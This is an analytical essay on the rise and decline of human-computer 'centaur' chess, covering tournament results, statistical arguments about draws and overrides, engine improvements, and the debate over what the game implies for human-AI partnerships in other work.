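On 19 July 2014, three months after the Battle ended, the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played four games against Stockfish 5 with the help of Rybka 3, an engine from 2008. Two chess enthusiasts, Tyson Mao and Jesse Levinson, devised the match to test whether a grandmaster could close the gap between a weaker engine and a stronger one. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014) gives ratings of about 3050 for Rybka and 3290 for Stockfish. Each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and Stockfish played without an opening library. Naroditsky lost the first three games and drew the fourth.

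A player rated 240 points below an opponent should score about 20%, or 0.8 of a point in four games. The team scored half a point. If the ratings are about right, Naroditsky and Rybka did no better than Rybka would probably have done alone. But four games leave a wide margin of error, and the match included no games by Rybka alone.

Naroditsky lost ground both by trusting Rybka and by overruling it. In the first game he followed its top suggestion on move 15, a quiet pawn move, and lost a pawn for nothing. By move 28 he had lost faith in the engine and rejected a correct recommendation. In the third game he panicked on move 15 and again overruled a correct suggestion, because he disliked opening a file near his king. He seems to have had no reliable way to tell when to trust the engine.

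Naroditsky did better when he chose the type of position. In the second game he picked a passive setup that was hard to break open, and rejected a Rybka move that would have allowed complications. His later analysis confirmed that he was right. The position held for some forty moves, until he grew tired and quickly played a losing pawn move that Rybka had briefly ranked first. In the fourth game he played the opening he knew best, over what he called Rybka's "vehement protests". Stockfish misjudged the position when the centre closed, then moved its pieces back and forth for about fifty moves until the rules made the game a draw. Stockfish still rated its own position as better, but Naroditsky thought he could have tried to win.

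### The 2017 Ultimate Challenge

InfinityChess held another event with $20,000 in prizes in 2017, the Ultimate Challenge. About 60 people had signed up before it began, and they went on to play 781 games. Much of the detail comes from a forum thread by Ozymandias and Steamhammer, *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, in which Molina, posting as Ozymandias, calculated a performance rating for each entrant. He rated entrants who had played in both modes separately as centaurs and as engines. His second list, compiled when most entrants had played 20 games, had these at the top, leaving out anyone with a single game:

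| Entrant | Mode | Rating | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zor | Engine | 2600 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Soloman | Engine | 2594 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Thomas_A_Anderson | Centaur | 2589 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| EtaoinShrdlu | Centaur | 2588 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Regina_H.Milch | Centaur | 2587 | 2 | 17 | 0 |

Zor's lead of 11 points over the best centaur amounts to one extra win. Zor also had favourable pairings. After 12 games, it was the only leading entrant that had played two opponents rated more than 200 points below it. The second of these opponents followed, up to move 26, an opening line that had already lost to Zor four rounds earlier.

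The order had changed by the end. In a later thread by Thomas A. Anderson, Cumnor and Ozymandias, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias wrote that the two best performers had been centaurs and that their lead over the best engines was "negligible". The official standings ranked entrants by points instead, and according to Ozymandias, Soloman tied for first place despite ranking only 17th by performance. The centaur Roland del Rio, who played as Thomas_A_Anderson, came third only on a tie-break, as he complained to Ozymandias on the forum. Either an engine or a centaur could therefore be called the strongest entrant, depending on the date and the ranking method.

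Comparing the leaders has another weakness: different people chose different modes. Thomas Zipproth, who built a widely used opening library, noted that some of the weakest players in the event had played mostly as centaurs. The second performance list allows a fairer comparison because some entrants appear in it twice. Nine of them had played at least four games in each mode. Four had higher ratings as centaurs and five as engines, and the average difference was less than one point. With so few games, the true average difference could be nearly 40 points in either direction, and players may have picked their mode to suit the opponent. But this is the only comparison from these tournaments that looks at the same people in both modes, and it shows no benefit from having them choose the moves.

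All of these figures rest on imperfect data. When Ozymandias checked the official database, he found eight games labelled with the wrong playing mode, using details such as which program, if any, the file recorded. He discarded forfeits and disconnections. When a blunder such as a mouse slip had decided a game, he counted it as a win only if the winner had clearly been winning anyway, and otherwise as a draw, because 89% of games in the event were drawn. These choices are sensible, but a single competitor made them, and reclassifying one game could change the order at the top of the list. Ozymandias also said that the organiser responded to his corrections by deleting the mode labels from the database. If so, nobody can easily repeat his work from the official files.

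The engine-only entries also involved a lot of human work. Zipproth thought most wins in the tournament came from errors in an opponent's prepared opening library or from games against a few weak entrants. Both kinds of entrant rely on such libraries, so comparing them measures only what people add during the game.

### Correspondence chess

No later event has replaced these two as a direct test. InfinityChess eventually suspended its server, and the longest continuous record of people playing with engines now comes from correspondence chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use engines, so a serious game is between two centaurs. They have days for each move, far more time than any freestyle player had.

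The 33rd world championship final began in November 2022 and ended in August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, recorded 126 draws and 10 wins. All ten wins came about because a competitor, the former world champion Aleksandr Dronov, died suddenly, so nobody won a game by playing better chess. Ten players, each with one of these wins and the rest draws, shared the title. The first thirty finals had each produced a single champion. Three players shared the 31st title, and Jon Edwards of the United States won the 32nd alone.

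The 126 draws in a row show that differences between the finalists, in judgment, hardware or hours of work, were too small to win a single game in almost three years. The final had no engine-only entrants, so it doesn't show whether humans add anything. The finalists may all have been adding nothing, or all adding about the same amount. The draws also don't prove that decisive games had become impossible, since a run that long would still occur about 5% of the time if one game in 42 were decisive.

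Correspondence players have said what they think they add. Jef Kaan, who also entered the Ultimate Challenge, gave two reasons for playing there as a centaur. He had his own opening analysis, which he could not use when an engine played automatically. He also thought Stockfish still had some weaknesses in judging positions, so at critical moments he consulted other engines and chose an aggressive move that one of them suggested and that matched his own hunch. Ozymandias replied that Kaan's two wins seemed to owe a good deal to his opponents' bad opening libraries. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* also places the human contribution mainly in the opening, where player and engine do the research together. ChessBase was promoting a database of correspondence games, so it had a reason to stress the human contribution.

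### How draws hide a difference

A side that wins six of every ten decisive games is clearly stronger, but its score depends on how many games are drawn. With no draws, it scores 60%. If 90% of games are drawn, it wins six games in a hundred, loses four, and scores 51%.

The number of games needed to detect a lead is approximately

n = 7.84 × s² / δ²

where δ is the lead over an even score and s² is the variance of a single result. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 90% draws, δ is 0.01. The variance is 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.01², or 0.0249, since only one game in ten departs from half a point. The formula then gives about 1,950 games.

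| Share of draws | Better side's score | Elo lead | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 70 | about 190 |
| 50% | 55% | 35 | about 380 |
| 90% | 51% | 7 | about 1,950 |
| 98% | 50.2% | 1.4 | about 9,800 |

In every row, the better side wins six out of ten decisive games. Its rating lead still shrinks from 70 points to almost nothing as the share of draws rises.

At the 2014 freestyle event, 61% of the games between centaurs and engines were drawn, and the centaurs won 65% of the rest. In 2017, 89% of games were drawn. If centaurs had still won 65% of the decisive games, their lead would have fallen from 40 rating points to about 11. Detecting a lead that small would have taken about 800 games between centaurs and engines, but all the entrants together played only 781 games, many of them between two engines or two centaurs. The 2017 results are therefore compatible with centaurs having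 the same advantage in decisive games that they appeared to have in 2014.

Newer engines still draw most of their games against each other. In the rating list *scct nn cs 68*, which includes a recent version of Stockfish, about 91% of games were draws, even though the organisers start them from more than a thousand different opening lines.

### Nothing to add, or no room to show it

Some of the strongest centaurs concluded that they no longer contributed anything. Patrik Schoupal, who played as EtaoinShrdlu and was fourth on the list above, wrote elsewhere in the *$20,000 ICUC* thread that humans could no longer suggest anything the engines did not already see. He said he might stop competing. His opinion is worth taking seriously because he had been among the best centaur players for a decade and had good reason to believe in his own skill. Del Rio was less sure. He liked to watch Schoupal's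 games because they contained good moves that were not the engines' first choice.

Nelson Hernandez, a member of the winning Intagrand team in 2014, explained in the same thread how skill could exist and still not affect the score. If chess is a draw with best play, as most of these players believed, a team can win only if its opponent makes a mistake. A team may find a more demanding move than its engine would have chosen, but strong engines on good hardware rarely make a mistake in reply, so the result is usually the same.

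Engines do make some mistakes. At an engine-only tournament in August 2017, one entrant's opening library led it into a bad position by move 13. Its version of Stockfish still rated the game as even on move 18, but rated its own position as clearly worse three moves later. White's next library move had scored almost 82% in earlier games, so anyone who had looked at the statistics would have known to avoid the line. Each side had only twelve minutes plus a second per move, and better preparation would have fixed the problem without a human at the board. Still, a well-informed person could have corrected an engine in a small number of positions.

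Such corrections can add only a limited amount. Ozymandias guessed that an entrant good enough for a top freestyle league would lose about one game in fifty. A human who turned all of those losses into draws would add half a point per fifty games, which is a lead of 7 Elo points. A human could gain more by provoking mistakes from opponents, but those opponents would seldom lose either. Humans are therefore unlikely to be making a large contribution that near-perfect play makes undetectable. They could well be making a small one, but the tournaments were never big enough to distinguish that from zero.

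People may have nothing left to contribute because engines have overtaken human judgment, or they may still see things that cannot change a drawn result, in which case part of the decline is due to the game itself. This distinction matters for explaining what happened, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants to score well from the normal starting position, because the practical advantage is gone in both cases.

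The economist Tyler Cowen offered evidence for the first view in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). He recalled that the human's main job had usually been deciding which engine to follow when they disagreed, and that for years engines had been too strong for human involvement of this kind to make sense. Engines later became more diverse, so choosing between them mattered again, but now a program made the choice. Cowen quoted a *Wired* article about a system that combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained to play differently, and switches to another when one gets stuck. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles by the mathematician Roger Penrose that chess programs tend to misjudge.

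This shows that software can do a job that centaurs once did, but not that it does the job better than a person would, since the researchers compared the system with AlphaZero and not with a human choosing among the same ten programs. Cowen also describes the job more narrowly than centaurs had practiced it. Nickel, for example, had worked with only one engine, and Alcala's most useful decision against Akhtar was his choice of opening.

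A better test is possible, because people who compare engines already have a way to deal with the draws. In *SPCC Super 3 Tournament*, Pohl starts games from openings that give one side a substantial advantage and plays each opening twice with the colours reversed. The side with the advantage has real chances to win and the other must work for a draw, so small differences in skill affect the result more often. Several of the 2017 players wanted something similar for freestyle chess. Del Rio suggested choosing the positions at random from a large set and having each pair of opponents play both sides.

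If such openings reduced draws to half of all games, detecting a 6-to-4 split in the decisive games would take about 380 games between centaurs and the same engines playing alone on the same hardware. Ten teams, each playing three games a week as in the Freestyle Battle, could finish in about three months. With 90% draws, they would need about fifteen months.

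## Why the human contribution shrank

A human improves on an engine only by finding a better move than the engine would have played. To improve results over many games, the human must find such moves reasonably often and recognise when they are better, because overriding the engine at every disagreement would also replace good moves with worse ones. As engines improved, their mistakes became rarer and smaller, and people found it harder to tell which of their disagreements with the engine were justified.

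### When overruling the engine pays

Let *q* be the share of decisions on which the human has a better move than the engine. On those decisions the human overrides the engine with probability *h* and gains *g* on average. On all the others, the human overrides with probability *f* and loses *l* on average. The human's net value per decision is

q·h·g − (1 − q)·f·l

Suppose a player overrides the engine 60% of the time when holding the better move and 2% of the time otherwise, and that *g* and *l* are both 1, so a good override gains as much as a bad one loses. If the player has the better move on 5% of decisions, the gain is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030 and the loss is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, so the player adds 0.011 per decision. If the engine improves until the player has the better move on only 1% of decisions, the gain drops to 0.006 and the loss rises to 0.020, so the player subtracts 0.014 per decision.

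| Decisions on which the human has the better move | Gain | Loss | Net value | Share of overrides that improve the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.060 | 0.018 | +0.042 | 77% |
| 5% | 0.030 | 0.019 | +0.011 | 61% |
| 3.2% | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.020 | −0.014 | 23% |

The player's judgment is the same in every row. Medical testing has the same problem. A test that wrongly flags 2% of healthy people is useful when the disease is common, but when the disease is rare, most of the people it flags are healthy.

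A sensible player would override the engine less often. To break even at 1%, this player would have to cut mistaken overrides from 2% of decisions to about 0.6%, or from nearly one per 40-move game to one every four games. The player would also have to keep acting on 60% of the good ideas, and greater caution would probably lower that share. Game records show the move a centaur played but not the one the engine recommended, so nobody can estimate *q*, *h* and *f* for real players from tournament results.

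Setting the gain from a good override (*g*) equal to the loss from a bad one (*l*) favors the human, because a strong engine's move is easier to spoil than to improve. If a bad override loses three times what a good one gains, the player needs a better move than the engine's on 9% of decisions to break even.

The formula also leaves out thinking time, whose value can be roughly estimated from test results in Stockfish's *Useful data*. In games with five seconds per side, 20% more thinking time added 33 to 38 Elo points to version 7 of the engine and about 25 to version 15. If the human uses a sixth of the team's time, a lone engine has 20% more thinking time than the team's engine. Extra time matters less in slower games. Each 1% of additional speed was worth about 2.1 points in ten-second games and 1.4 in one-minute games.

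This fits what players were saying at the time. In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tyler Cowen described a computer chess forum discussion in which some participants thought humans no longer added anything at ninety minutes per game but still did at a day per move. These were hobbyists' impressions, but the Freestyle Battle began three months later with a time limit very close to ninety minutes, and the centaurs' lead in it was too small to distinguish from luck.

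### How engines took over the centaur's work

In 2014 Nickel listed the ways a human could still improve the analysis. The human could manage the time, analyse critical lines more deeply, set the engine to examine one line or several, compare programs, choose between moves the engines rated equal, and apply knowledge of typical structures. Cowen's list from November 2013 was similar, but also included the traps a human can lay in an opponent's opening library. He expected most of these advantages to become harder to exploit as programs improved.

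Steering the search helped because an engine can spend minutes on the wrong lines. In Nickel's analysis of the win that Erdogan Günes missed in 2014, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the winning queen check by itself. Once someone entered the check and the obvious moves after it, the engine needed about half a minute to find the rook sacrifice that makes the check work. A human who suspected the check could therefore save roughly two and a half minutes.

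Later versions of the engine save that much time by themselves. In the project's tests, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in ten-second games, and about sixteen times as long in one-minute games. A sixfold gain would cut three minutes to thirty seconds. Much of the improvement comes from abandoning unpromising lines sooner. In one test, Stockfish 9 examined 208 million positions to reach a nominal depth of 30, while Stockfish 17.1 examined only 6 million. The time comparison is the better guide to strength because versions skip different lines to reach the same depth.

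Better hardware also shrank the human contribution. Going from one processor thread to eight added 179 Elo points to Stockfish in one-minute games. Nickel noticed that by 2014 an ordinary four-core computer correctly handled many positions, especially endings, that slower machines had got wrong a few years before. This reduced the advantage of owning an exceptional computer and left humans fewer engine errors to correct.

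Centaurs often asked an engine for a second candidate move, which weakens its play when time is limited. With the time fixed at a minute per game, Stockfish 15.1 lost 97 Elo points when it had to work out its two best moves instead of one. With the depth fixed and as much time as it needed, it gained 46 points from the same request. The second line therefore contains useful information, but on a single machine with limited time, the search for it weakens play more than the information helps. Dagh Nielsen had avoided this loss by running his wider search on another computer.

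DeepMind's AlphaZero automated the choice of which lines deserve attention. Earlier engines scored positions using features that grandmasters had helped design, such as pawn structure and king safety, and relied on programmers' rules for which lines to skip. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave their program only the rules of the game. It started with random moves and played against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusted a neural network to better predict the result and the moves that search had preferred. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. The probabilities direct the search to a few promising lines, and the expected result replaces the handmade scoring.

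AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, yet won their 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The match is a poor measure of which program was stronger, because they ran on different kinds of hardware and a fixed one minute per move kept Stockfish from saving time for hard decisions. But AlphaZero searched almost a thousand times fewer positions, so it must have chosen them very well, and it learned to do so without human examples. During training it also rediscovered the twelve most popular human openings.

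In August 2020, Stockfish, the engine most centaurs used, added a neural network. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes a small network that scores positions inside the existing fast search, replacing a formula built from chess concepts that experts had chosen. The network added 93 Elo points in a test of 60,000 games. Stockfish kept both methods for a time, then announced that version 16.1 had dropped the handmade formula. Long-range positional judgment had been the centaur's best-known strength. The experts who wrote the old formula had tried to encode the same kind of knowledge, but training a network on millions of scored positions captured it better.

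Comparing engines lost its value in a less direct way. Of the 21 entrants in the Freestyle Battle who told Nickel which programs they used, 18 named Stockfish, 14 Houdini and 12 Komodo. They typically chose Stockfish for its depth of calculation, Houdini for reliable positional play and Komodo for endings. A centaur who knew these reputations had some basis for deciding which program to trust when they disagreed. Cowen had pointed out that this gets harder as programs approach perfection, because their flaws are harder to recognise. Engines still disagree, but a human has to look deeper to find a serious disagreement and has less idea which engine is right.

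Developers have since built much of the second opinion into the engine itself. They trained Stockfish 14's network on billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and billions evaluated by Stockfish. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they used a strong Leela network to rescore all of the hundreds of billions of training positions. This differs from what a centaur did, since a centaur could notice a disagreement about the position on the board and investigate it. But two programs trained on overlapping judgments will probably disagree less often, and for less interesting reasons.

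The endgame tables that ZackS had used list perfect moves. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, a player who follows them never spoils a win or a draw, even under the rule that draws a game after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. An engine can consult the tables during its search, so it does not need a human to recognise that a distant ending is won.

But Stockfish now gains almost nothing from the tables either. Access to all positions with up to six pieces added about 15 Elo points to versions 6 to 11 and 2.7 to version 15, while a test of 50,000 games found no gain for version 17.1. In terms of the formula, *f* is zero because the tables never recommend a losing move in a drawn or won position, so the engine can follow their advice whenever they apply. The gain still vanished because the engine now plays these endings correctly without them, or nearly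 enough that the tables no longer make up for the time spent consulting them. Draws don't explain the result, since the testers started from unbalanced openings and only 45% of the games with version 17.1 were drawn.

Time management even became a weakness for human-computer teams. A human can tell an engine to stop pondering an obvious recapture and save its time for a difficult position. But an unattended engine plays its library moves instantly, collects the bonus seconds for each one, and prepares its reply while the opponent thinks. Nickel counted all of this among the engines' advantages in 2014.

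### Could anyone tell which move was better?

These advances explain why the human had the better move less often, but not how well people could identify the remaining cases, which depends on *h* and *f*. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) isolated this problem by replacing the human with Maia, a neural network trained on human games to predict what a person would play. The version they used imitates players rated about 1900. Its partner was Leela, which had learned entirely from self-play. Neither program searched ahead. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they disagreed.

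The teams played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish held to a very shallow search, taking each side of 500 opening positions. In the first experiment Maia and Leela were about equally strong, and scored 0.3995 and 0.3515 per game when they played alone. The teams therefore had to beat 0.3995 to show synergy. Shoresh and Loewenstein tried four kinds of manager:

- A *random* manager tossed a coin.
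- An *expert* manager was a stronger version of Stockfish, which scored both moves and picked the higher.
- A *trained* manager saw the position but not the two moves. It learned from games that the researchers had continued once from Maia's move and once from Leela's.
- An *oracle* played the game out after each move, using the actual opponent's replies, and picked the move that led to the better result.

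| Manager | Team's score | Elo gain over Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random | between Leela's and Maia's | none |
| Expert, shallowest search | 0.4775 | 55 |
| Expert, best result at any depth | 0.501 | 71 |
| Trained | 0.5435 | 101 |
| Oracle | 0.799 | 311 |

With its deepest search, the expert would have scored 0.942 if it had played the games itself, yet as a manager it barely improved on its shallow version. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to a "curse of knowledge". The expert rates each move as if it were going to play the rest of the game itself. A sharp move that would be excellent if the expert played on may lead to a position that Maia and Leela mishandle. A centaur who lets a very strong engine choose between two ideas, and then has to carry out the chosen one without it, faces a similar problem.

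The trained manager seems to have learned which kinds of position suit each player, rather than how to judge the moves themselves. Shoresh and Loewenstein measured which squares its network weighted most heavily. It gave more weight to pieces under attack than to safe ones, although nobody had taught it how the pieces move, and it gave no special weight to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's preferred moves. Weights like these are only indirect evidence of what a network uses.

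The kinds of position were hard to describe. In 1982 Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko had found that machines were better at tactical problems and humans at positional ones, especially those about pawn structure. A person can apply that rule at the board. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for a modern equivalent among fifteen simple features, such as the number of available moves and the freedom of the king, and found that no single feature mattered much. A large network given only these features could manage the team to a score of 0.47, but a simple weighted sum of them chose the same player every time. So there was a pattern, but a player could not keep it in mind during a game.

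The humans in centaur teams had usually worked with engines far stronger than themselves, and the later experiments come closer to that imbalance. Shoresh and Loewenstein paired an unchanged Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela, strengthening the opponent each time so that Leela alone scored about half. With the weakest version, both the expert and the trained manager still produced synergy, and this time the expert did better. With the two stronger versions, neither manager improved on Leela alone. The oracle still achieved considerable gains with every team while rarely choosing Maia's move.

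The oracle shows that, in some positions, playing Maia's move instead of Leela's would have improved the result against that opponent, and that a few such decisions can make a large difference. Its score is a conservative estimate of the best possible one, because it used a simplified simulation in which the stronger partner played all the remaining moves. These results don't establish that the weaker partner always has a lot to offer and that people merely fail to see it.

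But the oracle had information that no player has. It could choose a bad move because it had already seen this opponent fail to punish it, so its gains came partly from good chess and partly from foreseeing the opponent's mistakes. Seeing the future would help even if neither partner knew anything the other did not. Suppose two moves each win half the time, independently of each other. Someone who can see both results in advance will win 75% of the time, although neither move is better on average. A fairer test of what the humanlike partner contributes would replace Maia with an equally weak engine that does not imitate people, and measure how much of the oracle's gain remained. Shoresh and Loewenstein report no such comparison. Their manager was also trained on games against the opponent it later faced, so some of its advantage over the expert may have come from familiarity with that opponent.

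The simulation also leaves out most of what real centaurs did. Maia picks a move without examining lines, and it cannot consult an engine or prepare an opening. The results are best taken as evidence about one part of the job, choosing between two recommended moves. The methods for choosing that worked when the partners were equally strong stopped working when one was much stronger, even though some of the weaker partner's moves would still have helped.

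### The work that moved to before the game

Opening preparation was the human contribution that lasted longest, because someone still has to choose which positions to aim for, however fast the engines are. But people can do this before the game starts, along with choosing the engine and adjusting its settings, so it gives a centaur no advantage over an engine-only entrant. Computers also now do much of the opening analysis. Stockfish's announcement of version 17 describes a shared database of more than 45 billion analysed positions, which hundreds of processor cores had spent a year and a half expanding. A person can still decide which of those lines will trouble a particular opponent.

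If the human's work had changed this much, different people should have been good at it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tested this by following the same 112 players through ordinary, centaur and engine-only tournaments between 2000 and 2017. In ordinary chess, a player rated 183 points higher than another (one standard deviation in the sample) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose. In centaur games, a higher rating had no detectable effect on the chance of winning and only a slight effect on the chance of avoiding defeat. In engine-only games, it had no detectable effect on either.

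The engine's rating did not predict results either, presumably because anyone could download a top program cheaply or for free. Past success in the same format did predict them. Players one standard deviation better on that measure were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game and 8.4 points less likely to lose an engine-only game. In centaur chess this skill was unrelated to ordinary chess strength, and in engine-only chess the relation was weakly negative. Krakowski and colleagues found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average rating was 1994, the level of a good club player.

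Krakowski and colleagues call this a "human–machine capability", which may credit people with some of what their equipment did. They measure it from earlier results and do not control for hardware, so a player who always had a faster computer would look more skilled. The engine-only results also rest on 122 games. When they added engine ratings to the analysis, missing data cut the sample to 74 games and the effect of skill was no longer statistically significant.

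The study also does not show that chess knowledge was useless. A weak player who keeps entering freestyle tournaments probably has some other strength, such as programming, and this could hide a real benefit from knowing chess. Krakowski and colleagues checked for this selection effect and found that ratings in the different formats were similar at first and diverged later. Their results also held for centaur games from 2005 to 2008 alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein, who discuss the study, suspect that a centaur with no chess knowledge would fail, because even their trained manager had picked up some understanding of how the pieces relate. Both groups could be right if a centaur needs a moderate amount of chess knowledge and gains little from more.

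Krakowski and colleagues compared people with one another, not with engines playing alone, so lasting differences in skill do not imply that the best centaurs were beating the engine. In the earlier example, the human has the better move on 1% of decisions. A player who wrongly overrides the engine on 2% of the other decisions loses 0.014 per decision, and one who does so on 1% loses 0.004. The more careful player will keep finishing ahead in centaur tournaments, but both would score higher if they let the engine play.

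## 2010 to 2026: chess as a forecast for other work, and the tests that followed

In February 2010 the logician Harvey Friedman told a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics that he found it interesting how much better a human with a computer played chess than either alone. Kasparov had just published his essay crediting the two amateurs' victory to a better process. Another mathematician on the list replied that this advantage was already disappearing. Chow (2010), in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, noted that the amateurs had won two years before Rybka became the dominant engine, and expected future gains to come mainly from better programs. He thought Go was more promising for partnerships. Go programs still needed a seven-stone head start to beat top professionals, but they were improving quickly because they had begun to judge positions by playing random moves until the game ended.

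### The hopeful reading

Tyler Cowen based a forecast about employment on the opposite view. His book *Average Is Over* (2013), which has a chapter on freestyle chess, argues that workers will increasingly fall into two groups, depending on whether their skills complement intelligent machines or compete with them. In a September 2013 interview, quoted in Farnam Street's *Average Is Over*, Cowen said that a practised human with a computer would usually beat a computer alone, and called this "a good metaphor" for much of the future job market.

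In Cowen's account, the valuable skill was knowing what to ask. The best teams ran two or three programs and investigated the positions where the programs disagreed. Strong chess players did worse than one might expect because they were too tempted to substitute their own judgment for the programs'. Cowen named situations in which he might do better than Shredder, one of the engines the 2005 winners had used. They included complex strategic positions, some endgames, and moments when the program was grabbing material. He admitted that he did not always know whether he was in one of these situations.

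Cowen's interviewer applied the idea to medicine and suggested that a patient might prefer a modest doctor who accepts the machine's diagnosis to one with the best grades, and Cowen agreed. This is sensible advice for a patient, but it weakens the forecast, because a doctor who is right to defer nearly every time adds very little to the machine.

Farnam Street draws four lessons from the book, two of which conflict once machines improve. One is that human-computer teams are the best teams. Another is that adding a person below some critical level of skill makes the team worse than the machine alone. If that level rises with each new program, eventually nobody will be above it and the machine will do best alone.

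The evidence behind the book was also weaker than it looked. Cowen relied partly on Kenneth Regan's research, in which human-engine teams had played a strikingly large share of the most accurate games. Regan writes on his University at Buffalo site that his freestyle lists resemble the ones Cowen saw while writing the book. But the teams dominated only when Regan counted how often moves matched an engine's first choice, a measure that favored their forcing style of play. The games were also at least five years old when the book came out.

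Two months after the interview, Cowen himself wrote on Marginal Revolution that the book had raised the possibility that programs would soon be so good that a human gave them no advantage, and that this might now be happening. He imagined someone who trains to help a computer read medical scans and adds real value for thirteen years, but needs more time each year to improve on the machine, until they can no longer contribute. He still expected people to add insight for a long time by noticing where programs disagree. In chess, software has since taken over that job, as he reported in 2024.

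*How To Become A Centaur* makes a more theoretical case for lasting partnerships. It argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that humans and computers are strong on different ones. In its chess example, grandmasters are good at long-term strategy and computers at looking ahead through millions of moves, so together they beat either alone. The essay accepts that AI may catch up on the human dimensions, but then appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats every other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

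The theorem is true, but it doesn't guarantee people a useful advantage over machines. Nearly all the problems it averages over have no structure, and nobody will ever need to solve them. The theorem would still hold if a machine outperformed people on every problem anyone cares about and did worse on the rest. The essay's example is also out of date, because chess engines learned long-term strategy when they acquired neural networks.

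### Gwern's reply, and the case of Go

The writer known as Gwern made the best-known case against the hopeful reading in an obituary for advanced chess, which The Algorithmic Bridge quotes at length. Gwern divides the progress of automation into four phases. A machine is first "subhuman", then "human", then "superhuman" when it beats the best person. It becomes "ultrahuman" only when no person can improve its results by helping. People tend to notice the third phase, because a famous champion loses, but the fourth, which is the crossover, gets much less attention.

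In a 2018 Reddit comment preserved in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), Gwern put the point more sharply, accusing Cowen and others of fostering complacency. Gwern wrote that it should have been "beyond obvious" that engines would keep improving and that the human would soon be a net liability. Gwern also wrote that the centaur era had lasted "barely a decade" in chess and "a year at best" in Go.

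Cowen's post of November 2013 makes the charge of complacency somewhat unfair, at least to him. The figure for chess is defensible but depends heavily on when one starts and stops counting:

| Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First freestyle tournament, 2005 | Freestyle Battle, where luck could explain the centaurs' lead, 2014 | 9 years |
| First advanced chess match, 1998 | Ultimate Challenge, with a negligible gap, 2017 | 19 years |
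| Deep Blue's victory, 1997 | The Algorithmic Bridge's date for the end, 2020 | 23 years |

The first row measures how long centaurs had a demonstrated advantage over engines. Someone forecasting from the day a machine first beats the best human needs the longer count, because nobody tested centaurs against engines in the first eight years after Deep Blue's win. In a headline, avturchin turned Gwern's remark into a rule that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years. Gwern's comment contains no such rule, and chess is a counterexample if the count starts in 1997.

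Gwern also argued that the centaur era in chess would have been shorter if anyone had seriously researched computer chess after Deep Blue, or if the centaur tournaments had continued. More research would have ended the human contribution earlier by improving engines sooner, but more tournaments would only have revealed the end sooner. The date is uncertain because there was no major event for five years.

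The Go estimate runs from March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol four games to one, to May 2017, when a version called Master beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. AlphaGo lost its one game to Lee after badly misjudging the position, which Gwern calls a "delusion". If a champion partnered with AlphaGo could have spotted such delusions, the team might have beaten AlphaGo alone in 2016. Gwern thought that by the Ke Jie match, people were so far behind Master that they would have weakened a team. Later that year, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, surpassed Master.

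Gwern inferred "a year at best" from playing strength and cites no games between a human-Master team and Master alone, so the figure is a guess. It is plausible because Go programs improved so quickly. Chow's seven-stone handicap dates from 2010, and six years later a program beat one of the greatest players in history on even terms. A human can help a machine only while its strength lies within a certain range. Chow was right that Go programs would soon be strong enough to make good partners, but they passed through that range in perhaps a year, while chess engines took many years.

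### Do games with fixed rules tell us anything?

A commenter called norswap objected under avturchin's post that one cannot easily generalise from games with limited options and full information to the whole range of human work. Gwern answered about three years later that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov should not have written books making that generalisation "back when the generalization was one they liked". Gwern added that Cowen no longer brought it up. Cowen did return to the subject in 2024.

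The answer is a fair complaint about inconsistency, because anyone who cited centaur chess in 2013 as evidence for lasting partnerships should also accept what happened to it afterwards as evidence. But it doesn't refute norswap's objection. If chess is a poor guide to other work, both the optimists and Gwern were wrong to use it.

Gwern's argument depends on a machine that keeps improving, a human who improves much more slowly, and a task on which one can tell which of them did better. These conditions can be met without a board or fixed rules, but fixed rules make them easier to meet. A chess engine can play itself millions of times and learn from results that nobody disputes, while a manager's decision may take years to show its effects, and people may never agree on whether it was good. The end of centaur chess therefore shows that a human-computer partnership can become useless, but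 it doesn't by itself show when the same might happen in other work.

### Cyborg periods

A 2023 essay offers a vocabulary that makes the timing a separate question for each kind of work. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Cyborg periods*, divide the history of any domain into three stages:

- In the *human period*, humans are more powerful than AI.
- In the *cyborg period*, teams of humans and AI outperform both unaided humans and AI alone.
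- In the *AI period*, AI is more powerful than humans, and teams do about as well as AI alone.

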